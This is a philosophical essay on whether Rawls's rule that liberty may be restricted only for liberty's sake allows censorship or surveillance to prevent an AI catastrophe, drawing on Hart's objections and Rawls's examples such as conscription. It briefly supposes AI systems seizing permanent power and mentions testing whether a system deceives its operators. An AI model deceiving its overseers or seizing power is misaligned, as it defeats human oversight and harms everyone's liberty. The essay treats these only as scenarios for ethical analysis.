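# Restricting Liberty Only for the Sake of Liberty: Rawls's Rule and the Threat of an AI Catastrophe

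## Rawls's rule and the question an AI catastrophe puts to it

The priority of liberty is the American political philosopher John Rawls's (1921–2002) rule that a government may restrict a basic liberty, such as freedom of speech or the right to vote, only to protect basic liberties. It may not restrict one to make the country richer or raise the general welfare, however large the gain. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) made the rule part of justice as fairness, his account of a just society. He offered that account as an alternative to utilitarianism, the view that institutions should produce the greatest total satisfaction.

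Rawls's rule is awkward to apply to artificial intelligence. Suppose that advanced AI systems could cause a disaster that killed everyone or left everyone under a permanent dictatorship, and that a government could make this less likely by censoring some technical research or searching private computers. A utilitarian would weigh the lives saved against the harm done by the censorship or searches. Someone who accepts Rawls's rule cannot decide this way when a basic liberty is at stake, and has to ask whether the restriction protects liberty. The answer depends on how Rawls formulated the rule and which liberties he put on his list.

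### The original position

Rawls thought that the right principles of justice are those that free and equal people would agree on under fair conditions. He called the hypothetical meeting where they agree the original position, and the people at it the parties. The parties choose the principles that will govern the main institutions of their society, and their choice is final.

The veil of ignorance makes the meeting fair. No party knows his class, wealth, intelligence, strength, religion, moral convictions or goals in life, so none can tailor a principle to his own case. In Rawls's example, a man who knew he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would propose the opposite. The parties keep a general knowledge of economics, psychology and how societies work. They also know that they will want what Rawls called primary goods, which are useful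 whatever a person's plans are: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the basis of self-respect. Each tries to do well for himself, though he also cares about his immediate descendants.

Rawls thought such people would not choose utilitarianism, since it might require some of them to accept worse lives so that others could gain more. His clearest case was religion. A party who does not know whether his faith is the majority's cannot safely agree to let the majority suppress other faiths. Even if he was probably in the majority, gambling this way would show that he did not take his convictions seriously.

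To bring out the structure of this reasoning Rawls compared it with a rule from decision theory called maximin, which tells a person to compare options by their worst outcomes and take the option whose worst outcome is best. He gave a small table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars:

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
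| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin picks Decision 3 because its worst outcome is a gain of $500. A person who knew the odds might choose differently. If Circumstance 3 had an 80 percent chance and the other two 10 percent each, Decision 2 would be worth $1,110 on average and Decision 3 only $750. Rawls conceded that maximin is a poor guide in general, but he thought it reasonable when three conditions hold: the person cannot know the odds, cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept some possible outcomes of the other options. He argued that the original position meets all three conditions to a high degree.

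In Rawls's scheme, the parties reason from worst cases when they choose principles. They then choose a constitution, and later laws, knowing more about their society at each stage and following the principles they have already accepted. A legislature deciding what to do about AI is at that later stage, where the priority rule binds it. It therefore can't simply adopt whichever policy has the least terrible worst case, even though extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be.

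### Two principles, strictly ranked

Rawls argued that the parties would settle on two principles. The first entitles each person to the "most extensive total system" of basic liberties that everyone can have equally. After criticism from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, changed "most extensive total system" to "fully adequate scheme". The second principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged and are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

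Rawls's 1971 list of basic liberties, which he gave only "roughly speaking", covers political liberty (the right to vote and to stand for office); freedom of speech and assembly; liberty of thought and conscience; freedom of the person, along with the right to own personal property; and protection against arbitrary arrest and seizure. The list does not include the right to life separately, and Rawls described freedom of the person in more detail only in later versions.

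The priority covers only the liberties on this short list. Rawls was explicit that liberty as such, the mere absence of restraint, has no special standing. There is a general presumption against restricting people without good reason, but ordinary reasons can defeat it. The property right on the list does not cover factories or other productive assets. Rawls (1999) wrote in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* that justice as fairness includes no natural right to private property in the means of production. So a law that stops a company from doing something does not necessarily restrict a basic liberty, and when it does not, the priority rule does not forbid it.

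Rawls put the first principle strictly before the second, in what he called a lexical order. It works like the order of words in a dictionary, where "az" comes before "ba" because second letters matter only when the first letters are the same. Suppose we rank societies this way, writing each as a pair with its liberty first and its wealth second. A society at (10, 1) then ranks above one at (9, 1,000,000), and would do so however much wealth the second had. This is different from giving liberty a very heavy weight. If each unit of liberty counted for a thousand units of wealth, the first society would score 10,001 and the second 1,009,000, so the second would rank higher. A lexical order has no such exchange rate. The numbers only illustrate the ordering, since Rawls did not suppose that all liberties can be measured on one scale.

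Rawls also saw that if a principle that can never be fully satisfied comes first in such a ranking, the principles below it will never matter. He thought the principle of utility could not come first for this reason, since there is always more satisfaction to produce. His own first principle can come first because it sets definite requirements that a society can meet. But the same problem would return if someone read it as a demand to make the liberties as safe as possible from every threat. No society can bring the risk of catastrophe to zero, so a government pursuing that aim would never get to schools or wages.

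*The Priority of Liberty* (Taylor, 2014) gives two examples that show how much the ranking excludes. A legislature might want to fine people for advocating racist doctrines, because employers who absorb them will hire unfairly. Or it might want to punish the preaching of asceticism, because a population that stopped caring about goods would produce less, leaving less to redistribute to the poor. Both laws would serve the second principle, but the priority rule excludes them because they would restrict speech for the sake of something other than liberty. Rawls added that this holds even if the people who gain are the same people who lose the liberty, so a law cannot be justified on the ground that everyone it restricts will be better off.

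Taylor records that the political theorist Brian Barry called the rule "outlandishly extreme" and that Hart thought it "dogmatic". Rawls granted that a lexical order cannot be strictly correct in general and offered it as an approximation that holds under certain conditions. He argued mainly that once people reach a certain level of wealth, further material gains matter less and less to them, while their interest in deciding how to live grows stronger. Taylor, who defends the rule, thinks much of Rawls's case falls short, because showing that liberties serve a very important interest does not show that they always outrank every other interest. The argument he thinks can be repaired starts from the interest free people have in choosing and revising their own aims. If that interest comes before all others, so do the liberties that protect it.

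### The priority rule and its two cases

In the 1971 wording of his rule, Rawls wrote that "liberty can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". He required that a restriction leaving everyone with less extensive liberty strengthen the total system of liberties that all citizens share. A restriction that leaves some citizens with less liberty than others must be acceptable to those who have less.

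A limit on majority rule falls under the less extensive case. When a constitution puts certain laws beyond the reach of any majority, every voter loses a little political power, but their other liberties become safer. Rawls judged such trades from the standpoint of the representative equal citizen, an imagined person who has the same liberties as everyone else and no special interest to protect. The restriction is justified if this citizen would consider it a net gain for his freedom.

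Unequal liberty is harder to justify. If some people have extra votes, or one part of society has none, the arrangement must be justified to those with fewer or no votes on the grounds that it makes their own freedom more secure. Rawls allowed that unequal political liberty might conceivably have met this test in some past societies, but he did not think historical conditions had excused serfdom or religious intolerance.

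Both cases could arise with AI. A law forbidding anyone to publish certain technical results would make freedom of speech less extensive for all. A law placing only AI researchers under surveillance would make liberty unequal, and its supporters would have to justify it to the researchers.

Rawls required the rule only under "reasonably favorable conditions", in which a society's culture, its experience in running institutions and its level of wealth (which need not be high) would let it establish the basic liberties and let people use them, if the political will were there. Where these conditions are missing, he allowed a society to limit equal liberty, but only as far as needed to become one where everyone can enjoy it.

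### What an AI catastrophe would put at stake

If the ban on publishing certain results really would help to prevent an AI system from killing everyone, its supporters could argue that it satisfies Rawls's rule. The ban removes a small part of one liberty, while the catastrophe would remove every liberty entirely, from every citizen, at once and permanently. The representative equal citizen would give up the small part to keep the rest, so the ban strengthens the total system of liberty. The case for an ordinary limit on speech, such as one meant to prevent a riot, is much weaker. If the supporters' reasoning is sound, preventing an AI catastrophe is the strongest justification for restricting a liberty that Rawls's rule could admit.

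One doubt is whether being killed is a loss of liberty at all. A murdered woman can no longer vote, but nobody would describe the murder as taking away her vote. Life is not a separate item on Rawls's 1971 list of basic liberties, and he classed health and vigor among the natural goods, which institutions affect but do not hand out as they do rights. If death is a harm of some other kind, then under the rule, saving lives, even everyone's, does not justify restricting liberty. A government could censor research to keep public meetings free but not to keep the people at them alive. Most readers will find that absurd. To avoid it, they have to show that life belongs among the basic liberties or that protecting the liberties includes protecting the people who hold them, or give up the rule.

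Another doubt concerns probability. The ban would certainly restrict liberty, but the catastrophe might never happen. Suppose we compare the two by expected loss. If the whole system of liberties counts as 1 and the ban removes a thousandth of it, the ban is justified once it lowers the chance of total loss by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A smaller restriction needs a smaller reduction in risk, so a government could justify a long series of restrictions one at a time. Estimates of such small changes in the chance of an unprecedented event are also easy to dispute. Rawls designed the priority of liberty to keep basic rights out of calculations of this kind. But a government that ignored every danger until it was certain would protect nobody's liberty. The rule needs a standard of evidence between these two extremes, and the argument for the ban depends on where that standard is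 set.

The restriction itself might also damage liberty. A government that wanted to silence its opponents could use powers to inspect every large computer or to read researchers' correspondence, and a temporary emergency measure may become permanent, which is called entrenchment. A supporter of the ban has to weigh the risk of entrenchment on the same scale as the risk of catastrophe, because both threaten the whole system of liberties.

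How much force these doubts have depends on which disaster people mean, since "AI catastrophe" can refer to at least three.

Extinction raises the doubt about death in its purest form and strains the test Rawls attached to his rule. The test compares systems of liberty that citizens share, and extinction would leave neither citizens nor systems to compare. The natural reply is to ask which arrangement it is rational for a citizen alive now to prefer, which is how Rawls framed the choice. But that citizen may prefer to go on living for reasons that have little to do with liberty, which brings back the worry about what counts as a reason.

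Under permanent tyranny, people would stay alive but lose the vote, free speech and freedom of worship for good. A small group that controls very capable AI systems, or the systems themselves, would hold power that nobody else could ever take back. The doubt about death does not arise here, because everything lost is on Rawls's list of basic liberties. The worry about the restriction itself is greatest here, because a state strong enough to stop every other group from seizing such power would be well placed to keep it. An existential catastrophe, as this report uses the term, is either human extinction or a permanent tyranny in which people can no longer develop and use what Rawls came to call the two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good.

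The remaining possibility is a disaster from which societies recover. An attack carried out with the help of AI might kill millions of people, or cut off electricity and payments across a continent for months, and governments might suspend elections and public meetings until order returned. The dead would lose everything, but the survivors would eventually get their liberties back. If one counts only the survivors, a permanent restriction on speech could take away more liberty than the disaster it was meant to prevent. But a bad enough disaster could destroy the institutions and wealth that make up reasonably favorable conditions, and the priority of liberty holds only under those conditions. Preventing such a disaster would protect the conditions the liberties depend on, which arguably counts as acting for the sake of liberty.

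## What Rawls let the rule allow in 1971, and the evidence he asked for

Rawls explained the phrase "for the sake of liberty" only in general terms. A government may limit a basic liberty, he wrote, only to protect that liberty or another basic liberty properly, and to fit them all together in the best way. He worked through cases where he thought a restriction was justified and left readers to extend the reasoning. In the revised edition, he warned that his account gives no precise criterion for when a government may restrict a liberty, and that people must always rely partly on their own sense of balance. So to judge whether the rule allows a restriction meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, one has to compare that restriction with the ones he accepted, which range from the rules of a debate to the military draft.

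A basic liberty has two parts. A woman has liberty of conscience when the law leaves her free to practise a religion or none and other people have a legal duty not to stop her. A mob or a private company can therefore violate her liberty, as a government can, and a law that restrains private parties may protect it. A law restraining AI developers could in principle protect liberty in this way.

### Rules of order and a bill of rights

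If everyone at a meeting talks at once, nobody is heard. A rule that members speak in turn takes from each of them the freedom to speak whenever he likes, and in exchange each gets a hearing. The liberty lost and the liberty gained are both freedom of speech, and they belong to the same people. In 1971 Rawls described such rules as limits on freedom that people need if free speech is to be worth having. The revised edition has different wording: Rawls now held that rules of order merely regulate speech, and he kept the word "restriction" for measures such as a ban on arguing for certain religious, moral or political views. (Hart had objected in 1973 that rules of order make the liberty more valuable without making it any larger.)

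A ban on publishing dangerous technical results is not a rule of order under either wording, because it restricts what people may say. But instructions for building something are hardly a religious or political view, so the example leaves open how much protection they deserve.

Rawls argued for a bill of rights on the ground that voters give up a little power to make their other liberties safer. The same argument covers a second legislative chamber, courts that can strike down laws, and a requirement of more than a bare majority for certain measures. He measured the extent of political liberty by how far a bare majority can get its way, so each device reduces it. He held that the people writing a constitution should keep adding limits on majorities until the danger from losing a little more control over those in power just balances the security that liberty gains from one more limit. Rawls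 wrote no equation, but his condition can be written as *S*′(*x*) = *D*′(*x*), where *x* is the strength of the limits, *S*(*x*) the security they add, and *D*(*x*) the danger from weaker popular control. This condition identifies the best constitution provided that each further limit adds less security and more danger than the one before.

Rawls thus counted greater security for a liberty as a gain in liberty, even if no majority is about to abolish free speech. People who want to restrict AI research to lower a risk can appeal to this, but not to jobs or growth, which the rule excludes. Rawls left open whether any of these devices works. A restriction can be proposed for the right kind of reason and still be unjustified because it would not reduce the danger.

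### Conscription

Conscription takes much more from people. A conscript can't choose where he lives or what work he does during his service, and he may be killed. Rawls discussed conscription while asking when a citizen may refuse to fight. He called it "a drastic interference with the basic liberties of equal citizenship" and held that only the needs of national security could justify it. He defined those needs narrowly, as whatever a just society requires to preserve its just institutions. A state may draft people to defend liberty, including the liberty of people in other countries, but not to gain territory, wealth or power.

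The conscripts bear the loss, while the gain goes to every citizen and perhaps to foreigners too. That looks like a trade Rawls forbade in his discussion of religious sects that would suppress others if they could, where he wrote that a just state does not suppress some people's liberties simply to give others more. His answer for the draft was that citizens accept it as a fair way to share the burden of defence. The risks should fall more or less evenly on everyone over a lifetime, with no avoidable class bias in choosing who serves. If every citizen serves for a year at nineteen, each gives up the same year and gets the same protection, so the representative equal citizen can weigh the two from his own standpoint, which he cannot do when the burden falls on one group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* records that in the 1960s he spoke out against the Vietnam draft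 because it discriminated against black and poor Americans.

Even an equally shared burden may not be enough. Taylor (2003), in *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty*, argues that the parties in the original position will refuse any principle whose results they might be unable to live with. If they gave the integrity of the person less than strict priority, they might end up under a law that forced living people to give up organs, or one that made the talented work for the benefit of the poor. The draft also puts people's bodies at the state's disposal, but it does so to defend free institutions, while the organ law would do so to treat disease.

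The difference shrinks if saving lives counts as saving liberty, because the state could then hold a fair lottery for kidneys and claim to be acting for liberty's sake. Someone who argues that preventing mass death serves liberty therefore needs to explain why the same argument would not justify the lottery. One reason might be that liberty, in Rawls's sense, is protection against interference by other people, and kidney failure is not interference. On that view, a disaster that people cause with AI could count as an invasion of liberty, but an asteroid strike could not.

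Conscription resembles restrictions meant to prevent an AI catastrophe more closely than Rawls's milder examples do. The loss of liberty is immediate and certain, but the benefit is uncertain, because the country may lose the war anyway or the enemy might have turned back without a fight. The state hopes to prevent its citizens from losing all their liberties together. Rawls accepted conscription for this purpose even though some conscripts die, and a supporter of a ban on publishing certain research can point out that the ban kills nobody.

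The comparison also supports opponents of censorship. If a free society may send people to die for its institutions, its members may also reasonably prefer some risk of death to life under censorship. That is a good argument about dangers that free institutions would survive, but it is weak for extinction, since nobody would be left to benefit from the preserved liberty.

The comparison fails in three ways. Rawls assumed that the danger to a well-ordered society comes from an unjustified attack from outside, so citizens know who the enemy is. An AI catastrophe might come from a domestic company, a criminal group or a system that its own makers could not control, and people disagree about which to expect. A government that cannot identify the source of the danger has no obvious limit on whom it may restrain.

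The war in Rawls's case has also already begun. Nobody needs a theory to believe in an invading army. (Rawls did add that a conscript army might be justified simply because a government is less likely to use it for unjust foreign adventures, which suggests that he wasn't thinking only of wartime. But history supplies plenty of evidence about the misuse of armies.)

Finally, conscripts go home when their term is over or the war ends. A law against dangerous AI research would have no such end, because the reason for it would last as long as anyone could build the dangerous system. The law might therefore take less liberty from each person than the draft does and still take more in total.

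Rawls also let conscripts check the state by refusing to serve if the government is fighting for economic advantage or national power, or if its forces regularly break the moral rules of war. He thought it could be reasonable to refuse all military service for the foreseeable future, because powerful states often fight unjustly. He wanted citizens to be willing to resist, since states often have predatory aims and people tend to defer to their governments about war. Citizens have a harder time checking a government that bans the publication of research, because the ban may hide the facts they need to judge whether the ban is necessary.

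Rawls held that even in a just war, a state must not fight in ways that encourage contempt for human life and so endanger its own citizens and everyone else. He was writing about the conduct of war, but the point extends naturally to a government that builds dangerous AI systems in the name of defence.

### Armed bands and the cost of enforcement

Rawls also imagined a domestic danger that had not yet turned violent. Members of rival religious sects are collecting weapons and forming armed bands. The government makes it a crime to possess firearms and treats a gun found in someone's house as enough for a conviction, unless the resident can prove that someone else put it there. It does not matter whether the resident knew about the gun or had taken reasonable care. The law therefore punishes some people for things they couldn't have avoided, which Rawls counted as a breach of the rule of law.

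Still, he thought the representative citizen might accept it as the lesser loss of liberty, provided the penalties were not too severe. Each citizen would run a small risk of wrongful punishment in return for a lower risk of civil war.

This case resembles AI more than the draft does in one respect, because the government acts before the violence and controls a dangerous object. A licence for very large computers would work the same way. But the sects are arming openly, and people know the harm that armed bands do.

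In the same section, Rawls argued that people will want a government with the power to punish, because otherwise each will suspect that others are breaking the rules. But this power has two disadvantages, the taxes that pay for it and the likelihood that officials will wrongly interfere with citizens' freedom. He thought it rational to set up such a government only if these disadvantages are smaller than the loss of liberty that disorder would bring. On this reasoning, a supporter of AI restrictions must count the likelihood of their misuse as a loss of liberty, even if the first officials are honest.

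### The evidence needed to restrict conscience

Rawls gave his fullest account of evidence in section 34, on religious toleration. He accepted that the state may limit liberty of conscience to keep public order and security. A believer then loses the freedom to act on her faith in ways that would destroy the peace, but she and everyone else keep the conditions they need to practise any faith at all. He argued that the parties in the original position would give the government this power because a breakdown of order endangers everyone's liberty, not because order ranks above religion.

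Rawls put a strict condition on this power, worded the same in the 1971 and revised editions. The government may limit liberty of conscience only when there is "a reasonable expectation" that failing to do so will damage public order. That expectation must rest on "evidence and ways of reasoning acceptable to all", meaning ordinary observation and generally recognized modes of thought, including the methods of science "where these are not controversial". The damage must also be "reasonably certain or imminent", not merely possible or "in certain cases even probable". Rawls explained this demand by the high place of liberty of conscience and freedom of thought, so it applies to limits on freedom of thought too.

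He tested some old arguments for persecution in this way. Thomas Aquinas had argued that if a state may execute people for counterfeiting money, which sustains the life of the body, it may surely execute heretics for corrupting faith, which is the life of the soul. Rawls replied that nobody can establish the premise about the soul by commonly recognized reasoning. Rousseau wanted to ban religions that teach that outsiders are damned, because he thought their followers could never live in peace with people they believed God would punish. Unlike Aquinas's premise, this is a claim about public order, but Rawls thought experience had refuted it. He concluded that a psychological argument worked out in advance, "however plausible", is not enough, and that common experience has to establish the danger.

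Rawls did see an important difference between the two kinds of error. Experience could have corrected Rousseau and Locke, but not Aquinas. Locke opposed tolerating Catholics and atheists because he thought they could not be trusted to keep the bonds of civil society.

### Experts who disagree about a disaster that has never happened

Suppose a government wants to ban the publication of certain AI results. Some researchers believe that advanced systems may well kill everyone, and others think this very unlikely. The disagreement does not by itself defeat the proposal, because Rawls asked for shared evidence and ways of reasoning but allowed people to reach different conclusions. Two engineers may disagree about whether a bridge will fall while accepting the same measurements and the same physics. AI researchers, however, also disagree about whether arguments from the likely goals of future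 systems, or averages of expert guesses, are good evidence at all. So far as the case for the ban depends on methods like these, it fails Rawls's condition.

The government also can't simply follow the experts who are most worried. Rawls objected that departing from generally recognized reasoning privileges some people's views over others'. In discussing civil disobedience in the same 1971 book, he explained that the standard works in a science carry weight because they sum up a consensus among many people who have each judged the evidence for themselves. Where researchers have reached no consensus, a government can't appeal to scientific authority of this kind.

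Suppose the experts do agree that there is a 5 percent chance of extinction unless the government bans publication. The expected loss is enormous, but the disaster is merely possible, and the size of the loss is not part of Rawls's test. Read literally, the test would let a government forbid a march that was almost certain to end in a riot, but not ban publication to remove a 5 percent chance that everyone dies.

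This is hard to accept, but the text gives some room to avoid it. Rawls wrote that "in certain cases" even probable damage is not enough, which implies that it is enough in others. He also accepted weaker evidence elsewhere. Nobody has to show that an oppressive majority is about to take power before adopting a bill of rights, and he said only that the law against firearms "may" forestall the armed bands. The strict standard seems to be specific to liberty of conscience and thought. If so, a limit on who may own very large computers would need less evidence than a ban on publishing an idea, assuming the limit restricted a basic liberty at all.

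A better reason for relaxing the standard is that Rawls could insist on near certainty because the country would survive a mistake. If a government waits too long to stop a riot, the country can learn from the experience. Waiting for common experience isn't safe with extinction, because if the worried experts were proved right, nobody would be left to act on it.

Rawls expected an intolerant sect to grow tolerant over time if it enjoyed the benefits of a just constitution, so he thought a secure society had no reason to suppress it. But he recognized that a sect might start out so strong, or grow so fast, that it would not have time to change. He called this a practical dilemma that philosophy alone cannot resolve, and held that the answer depends on the circumstances. He did allow the tolerant to restrict the sect when they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and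 the institutions of liberty are in danger. This wording is looser than section 34's "reasonably certain or imminent", and the passage gives better support for using the rule against a fast-moving technology.

But if a large enough loss can make up for weak evidence, Aquinas again has a case for intolerance. An inquisitor could say that eternal damnation is worse than any earthly disaster and that proof would come too late. Rawls's distinction between Aquinas and Locke suggests a limit. Claims about AI concern what machines and people will do in this world, and researchers can test many of them on existing systems. They can check, for example, whether a system deceives its operators or helps a novice make a weapon, even though they cannot run a trial of extinction.

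The most defensible extension of Rawls's test would therefore let a government act before the disaster is certain. The government would have to establish as many of the steps towards the disaster as it could, using methods its opponents also accept, and repeal the restriction if later evidence went against it. This is looser than what Rawls wrote about conscience, but it keeps his central requirement that citizens be able to check the reasons for limiting their liberty.

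### Prisoners of war

In section 39 Rawls imagined a group of city-states that have always killed the soldiers they capture, but then agree by treaty to keep captives as slaves instead. A slave has lost nearly every basic liberty, yet Rawls thought this form of slavery might be less unjust than the killing it replaced. The text is the same in both editions.

In Rawls's example, all citizens risk capture, and the city-states that make the treaty are more or less equal, so no group enslaves another that could never do the same in return. The slaves must not be treated too severely, and their children are born free. Rawls thought the arrangement defensible only as an advance on what came before, and expected the states to abandon it in time because exchanging prisoners would be better still. He denied that it could justify hereditary slavery or serfdom, or that anyone could defend slavery on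 the ground that some people's gains outweigh others' losses.

Rawls's limits on the example leave little room to argue from it, as a supporter of drastic AI restrictions might, that almost any loss of liberty is acceptable if the alternative is death. The captives would certainly die without the treaty, whereas an AI restriction guards against a risk of uncertain size. Rawls also requires that the slavery not pass to the next generation, which counts against a permanent AI restriction because people not yet born would inherit it.

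It is less clear what the example implies about life. Rawls might have meant that death is the greatest loss of liberty, since a slave may one day go free. But he called the new custom of enslaving captives instead of killing them "less unjust", and did not claim that it gives them more liberty. The example also comes from a world without the favorable conditions under which the priority of liberty strictly holds. Killing a captive may be a worse wrong than enslaving him for reasons the rule does not cover. If so, the example shows that Rawls would sometimes accept a loss of liberty to save lives, but not that he thought this was done for the sake of liberty.

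## Hart's objection of 1973 and Rawls's revision of 1982

Rawls's rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) lets a government restrict a liberty if the restriction strengthens the total system of liberties. Applying the rule requires judging whether one system is stronger than another, and the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that people usually can. In his 1973 article "Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority", he also pointed out that many ordinary laws restrict liberty to protect people from harm, which the rule seems to forbid. Rawls replied in a 1981 lecture, which he expanded and published in 1982, and he rewrote his first principle. A restriction meant to prevent an AI catastrophe therefore has to pass a different test from the 1971 one.

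Hart took the rule to cover only the liberties on Rawls's list, a reading that Rawls later confirmed, and he worried about what the list left out. Sexual freedom and the freedom to drink alcohol or take drugs seemed to have no place on it, so a government could limit them for ordinary reasons. (The freedom to run a very large computer is missing too.)

### Whether liberty comes in amounts

Hart thought most serious conflicts between liberties resemble the one that rules of debate settle. These rules give speakers something they value more than the liberty they give up, but not a larger liberty. To settle such a conflict, we have to decide which liberty is worth more, but Rawls had written as if we only had to ask which arrangement contained more liberty.

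Suppose a country must choose between two constitutions. Constitution A lets a majority pass almost any law, which gives voters great power but leaves unpopular speakers unprotected. Constitution B bars the majority from restricting speech. The scores below are invented, since neither Hart nor Rawls assigned numbers to liberties.

| | Political liberty | Freedom of speech | Total if political liberty counts double | Total if both count equally |
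|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution A | 9 | 4 | 22 | 13 |
| Constitution B | 6 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| After a catastrophe that ends every liberty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A citizen who cares most about voting finds more liberty under A, and one who cares equally about both finds more under B. Rawls had said that the representative equal citizen should decide such conflicts. But Hart saw no reason to expect all reasonable citizens to rank the liberties alike, and without an agreed ranking, "greater liberty" has no definite meaning here.

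Hart allowed that the idea of an amount of liberty makes sense in some cases, such as Rawls's own example of conscription. When a country drafts soldiers to defend its free institutions, one might plausibly say that only the extent of liberty is at stake, because a temporary loss prevents a far larger one. The example works because a conqueror would take liberties of every kind, including those the draft suspends. Citizens can therefore judge that they are better off keeping both the vote and free speech without deciding which matters more.

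A catastrophe that ended every liberty would be the extreme case of this kind. The bottom row of the table is zero no matter how anyone ranks the liberties. If the catastrophe were certain to happen without a restriction and certain not to happen with it, Hart's difficulty about measurement would disappear.

Hart's objection returns when the catastrophe is only possible. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a ban on publishing certain research would cut it to 3 percent. Count a citizen's whole system of liberties as 1, and let *c* be the share of it that she thinks the ban costs her. Without the ban she can expect to keep 0.95. With it she can expect 0.97 × (1 − *c*), which is larger only if *c* is below about 0.02. A shopkeeper who never reads technical papers might put *c* at 0.001, while a scientist who has built her life around open publication might put it at 0.05.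 The shopkeeper would then conclude that the ban increases her liberty and the scientist that it reduces hers, even though they agree on every fact about the risk.

The disagreement stops mattering when the reduction in risk is large enough. If the ban cut the chance of catastrophe from 30 percent to 10 percent, anyone who valued the lost liberty at less than about a fifth of all their liberty would gain, and that probably includes the scientist. So the objection about measurement weakens as the restriction gets milder and the danger it removes gets larger.

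Hart's objection also still applies to some kinds of tyranny. A regime that used AI to abolish elections permanently might still leave religion and private life alone. Rawls noted that one strand of liberal thought, which he traced to the French writer Benjamin Constant, values the civil liberties above the political ones. Someone who shares that view might prefer such a regime to a democracy that reads everyone's letters to prevent it. To say which of the two has more liberty, one has to rank the liberties.

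### Harm that is not a loss of liberty

Laws against libel and against publishing intimate facts about private people restrict speech. Rules that limit car use to protect the environment restrict what people may do with their own property. Hart observed that most people think protection from harm justifies such laws, even though the harm is not a loss of any liberty on Rawls's list. A lecturer at Pomona College points out in class notes that, since privacy is not one of the basic liberties, a government following Rawls's rule literally could never limit speech to protect it. Hart doubted that Rawls meant this.

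Hart considered two ways in which Rawls might fill the gap. One is to argue that harming people does reduce their liberty, because an injury weakens the victim's power to act and people who know that others may freely injure them will be afraid to do much. Hart found this implausible except for serious physical harm. Even there, he thought, people would often set different limits on conduct if pain and distress did not count in their own right.

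The other way is through Rawls's natural duties, which bind people whether or not they have agreed to them. They include duties not to injure the innocent and not to cause unnecessary suffering, and Rawls held that the parties in the original position would accept them. Hart replied that these are standards for individuals, while the priority rule governs institutions. A man's duty not to hurt his neighbour does not by itself show that the state may restrict a basic liberty to stop him.

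A defender of Rawls could answer that the basic liberties never included a freedom to break natural duties. Freedom of speech would then not cover libel, so a libel law would not restrict it. This removes the contradiction but shifts the dispute to where each liberty ends. If a government may say that freedom of speech never included speech that endangers others, the priority rule no longer protects speech that the government thinks dangerous.

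The argument from injury is strongest when the harm is the death of everyone, because death takes away all of a person's power to act, while an injury such as a broken arm takes away only some. Yet Hart's doubt remains, because loss of liberty does not seem to be the main thing wrong with killing. Nickel (1994), in *Rethinking Rawls's Theory of Liberty and Rights*, says that people want to avoid being stabbed mainly because of the pain, the damage to their health and the risk of death. If two disasters killed everyone on the same day, one painlessly and the other in agony, they would end the same liberties, but anyone would think the painful one worse.

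Someone who supports a ban on certain research can admit that the deaths in a catastrophe would be a better reason for it than the loss of liberty, and still keep the argument. Rawls's rule requires a restriction to protect liberty, but liberty need not be the only good it protects. If the loss of every liberty is enough to justify the ban, the ban satisfies the rule. But the supporter can't count the deaths as well when the loss of liberty falls short.

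That limit matters for smaller disasters. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would kill ten thousand people and leave the constitution untouched. Almost everyone would accept a law against publishing instructions for the attack. But if only liberty counts, the case for the law is much weaker, since nearly all citizens would still have their full system of liberties after the attack. Here Hart's objection shows a fault in the rule as Rawls stated it in 1971.

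Hart also argued that when everyone gains the same freedom, each person is exposed to what others do with it and may be worse off overall. If an engineer is free to publish anything she discovers, for example, so is every other engineer, including the careless ones. Whether it is rational to want the freedom depends on whether the benefits of using it outweigh the dangers of others using it, and those dangers include harm as well as lost liberty.

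### The two moral powers

In 1982 Rawls described two serious gaps that Hart had found in his theory. Rawls had not adequately explained why the parties in the original position would adopt the basic liberties and give them priority. He had also given no satisfactory criterion for adjusting the liberties to one another in a constitution, in legislation and in court.

Hart had tested the priority of liberty by comparing the worst outcomes with and without the rule. With it, the worst-off person might be someone forbidden to give up a liberty he hardly uses for a large material gain he would gladly take, and without it, someone who loses a liberty she values. Hart thought the parties could not tell which was worse, so maximin could not settle whether to adopt the rule. He suspected that Rawls had, without saying so, given the parties his own ideal of a public-spirited citizen who would never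 trade political activity for comfort.

Rawls accepted part of Hart's objection. He said his argument did rest on a liberal idea of the person, but a different one. He also withdrew his 1971 argument from the shrinking importance of material gains, which he now thought incompatible with the idea that a free person's interests form a hierarchy.

He replaced that argument with a conception of citizens as people who can cooperate on fair terms throughout their lives. This requires two capacities, which he called moral powers. The capacity for a sense of justice is the ability to understand and apply fair terms of cooperation and normally to want to act on them. The capacity for a conception of the good is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what makes a life worthwhile, including one's attachments to people and groups and one's religious or philosophical outlook. Anyone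 who has both powers to a minimum degree is a full and equal citizen, and greater talent above that minimum gives no higher standing.

The parties now represent such citizens, and they choose the basic liberties because people need them to develop and use the two powers. A woman raised in one religion may come to think it wrong, and she can find this out only if she is free to consider other views and make her own mistakes. She also benefits if her fellow citizens have a reliable sense of justice, because a society whose members trust one another relies less on punishment, which is expensive and can itself threaten liberty. A public guarantee of equal liberties also supports her self-respect.

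Rawls's last ground is that people can together realize abilities that nobody could develop alone. He imagined musicians who could each have learned any instrument equally well. Each masters one, and they play together as an orchestra. He thought a just society can be a good of this kind for all its members, and that equal liberties help to make it one.

Supporters of AI restrictions can argue more clearly from the two powers than from the 1971 text. If the liberties matter because people need them to use the two powers, then a disaster that permanently ends the use of those powers defeats the purpose of every liberty. Extinction and permanent tyranny can therefore belong under one heading, because the dead no longer have the powers and the subjects of a permanent tyranny cannot properly develop or use them.

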